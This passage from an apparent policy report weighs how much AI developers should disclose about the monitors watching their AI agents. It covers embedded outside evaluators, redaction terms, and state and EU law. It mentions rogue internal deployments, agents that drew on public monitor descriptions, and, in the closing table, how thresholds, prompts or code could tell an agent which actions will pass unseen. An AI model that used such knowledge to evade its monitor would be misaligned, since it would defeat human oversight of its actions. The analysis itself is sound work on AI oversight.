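A developer can also show the monitor's full design to a few outsiders and publish only their conclusions. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can read the monitor's code and thresholds, question the people who run it, and test the live system. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model can't replace embedded assessment, because many risks depend on how the company operates, including whether its monitors cover every deployment.

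monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, turn this into a set of claims for evaluators to test. One is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models. Another is that they would detect a rogue deployment, in which a model runs inside the company without permission. A third is that the monitors themselves deserve trust, which is far from certain when a company builds them from its own models.

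Under this arrangement, evaluators learn things that competitors would like to know, so that information also needs protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised access, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They would let the developer redact sensitive details from the evaluator's report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

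Confidentiality agreements have limits too. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court might similarly order an evaluator to hand over notes on a monitor.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the resulting projects, in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Part of their task is to find out whether OpenAI could detect reasoning about how to subvert its safeguards.

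*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms governing what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

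These terms protect the monitor's design and let readers see where evidence is missing, but readers may still have to accept an important conclusion without the evidence for it. Mowshowitz welcomes the project and the choice of organisations but argues that the access is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

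A lack of resources could seriously limit independent assessments. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and the investigators could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, because companies often change their monitors and findings soon go out of date. They also want a detailed public report at least every three months. Few organisations can currently do this work.

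### What the law requires

The legal provisions that Charnock and colleagues cite rely heavily on officials and auditors. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials therefore receive information that the company doesn't have to make public or share with its own AI agents.

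Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but testing a model may reveal little about the monitor around it. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The law also requires these developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with it.

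None of these provisions, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, specifically requires a company to publish its monitor's thresholds, prompts, code, coverage or miss rates. OpenAI's redaction terms come from its agreement with Apollo, so evaluators at another company might have to accept stricter ones.

### Which details are worth publishing

The balance between openness and secrecy differs from one detail of a monitor to another, and so does the strength of the evidence.

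| Detail | What outsiders could check | What an agent might learn | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a monitor exists | Whether the company has promised any oversight | Little, if it already assumes that people are watching | Mostly argument; experiments on knowledge of monitoring disagree |
| Coverage | Which kinds of work nobody monitors | Almost nothing from a total, but a list of gaps shows where to act | The July incident supports the benefit; the risk is an inference |
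| Error rates | Whether the monitor works, and whether it is getting worse | Its general chances from an average, or its best option from a breakdown | Published tests support the benefit; the risk is an inference |
| General design | Whether the monitor depends on a weak source of evidence or an untrustworthy model | What evidence the monitor uses | METR's findings support expert access; the July incident shows that agents use public descriptions |
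| Thresholds and prompts | Whether the company has quietly made the monitor more lenient | Which actions are likely to pass | Evidence from watermarks and games; little direct evidence from AI agents |
| Code | Whether the monitor contains bugs or leaves traffic out | How to predict verdicts, or run a copy if it also has any model the monitor uses | Strong evidence from other software; little direct evidence from AI agents |

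The case for publication is strongest for a monitor's coverage by broad type of work and its average error rates. Outsiders can't judge the monitor without this information, and it gives an agent little help in choosing a particular violation. The case is weakest for thresholds and prompts, because the public can learn most of what it needs to know about their effect from a measured miss rate, and an evaluator inside the company can check whether they have changed.

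Whether to keep the general design secret is harder to decide. A company could reveal, for example, that it uses an older model to monitor a newer one. Experts could then question whether the older model can follow the newer one's work. An agent would also learn something about its monitor, but it couldn't calculate the monitor's verdict from that fact alone.

Code is easier to share with evaluators than with the public, at least until the company has fixed the flaws they find. A company can publish a withheld detail later, but it can't remove a published detail from models that have already trained on it.
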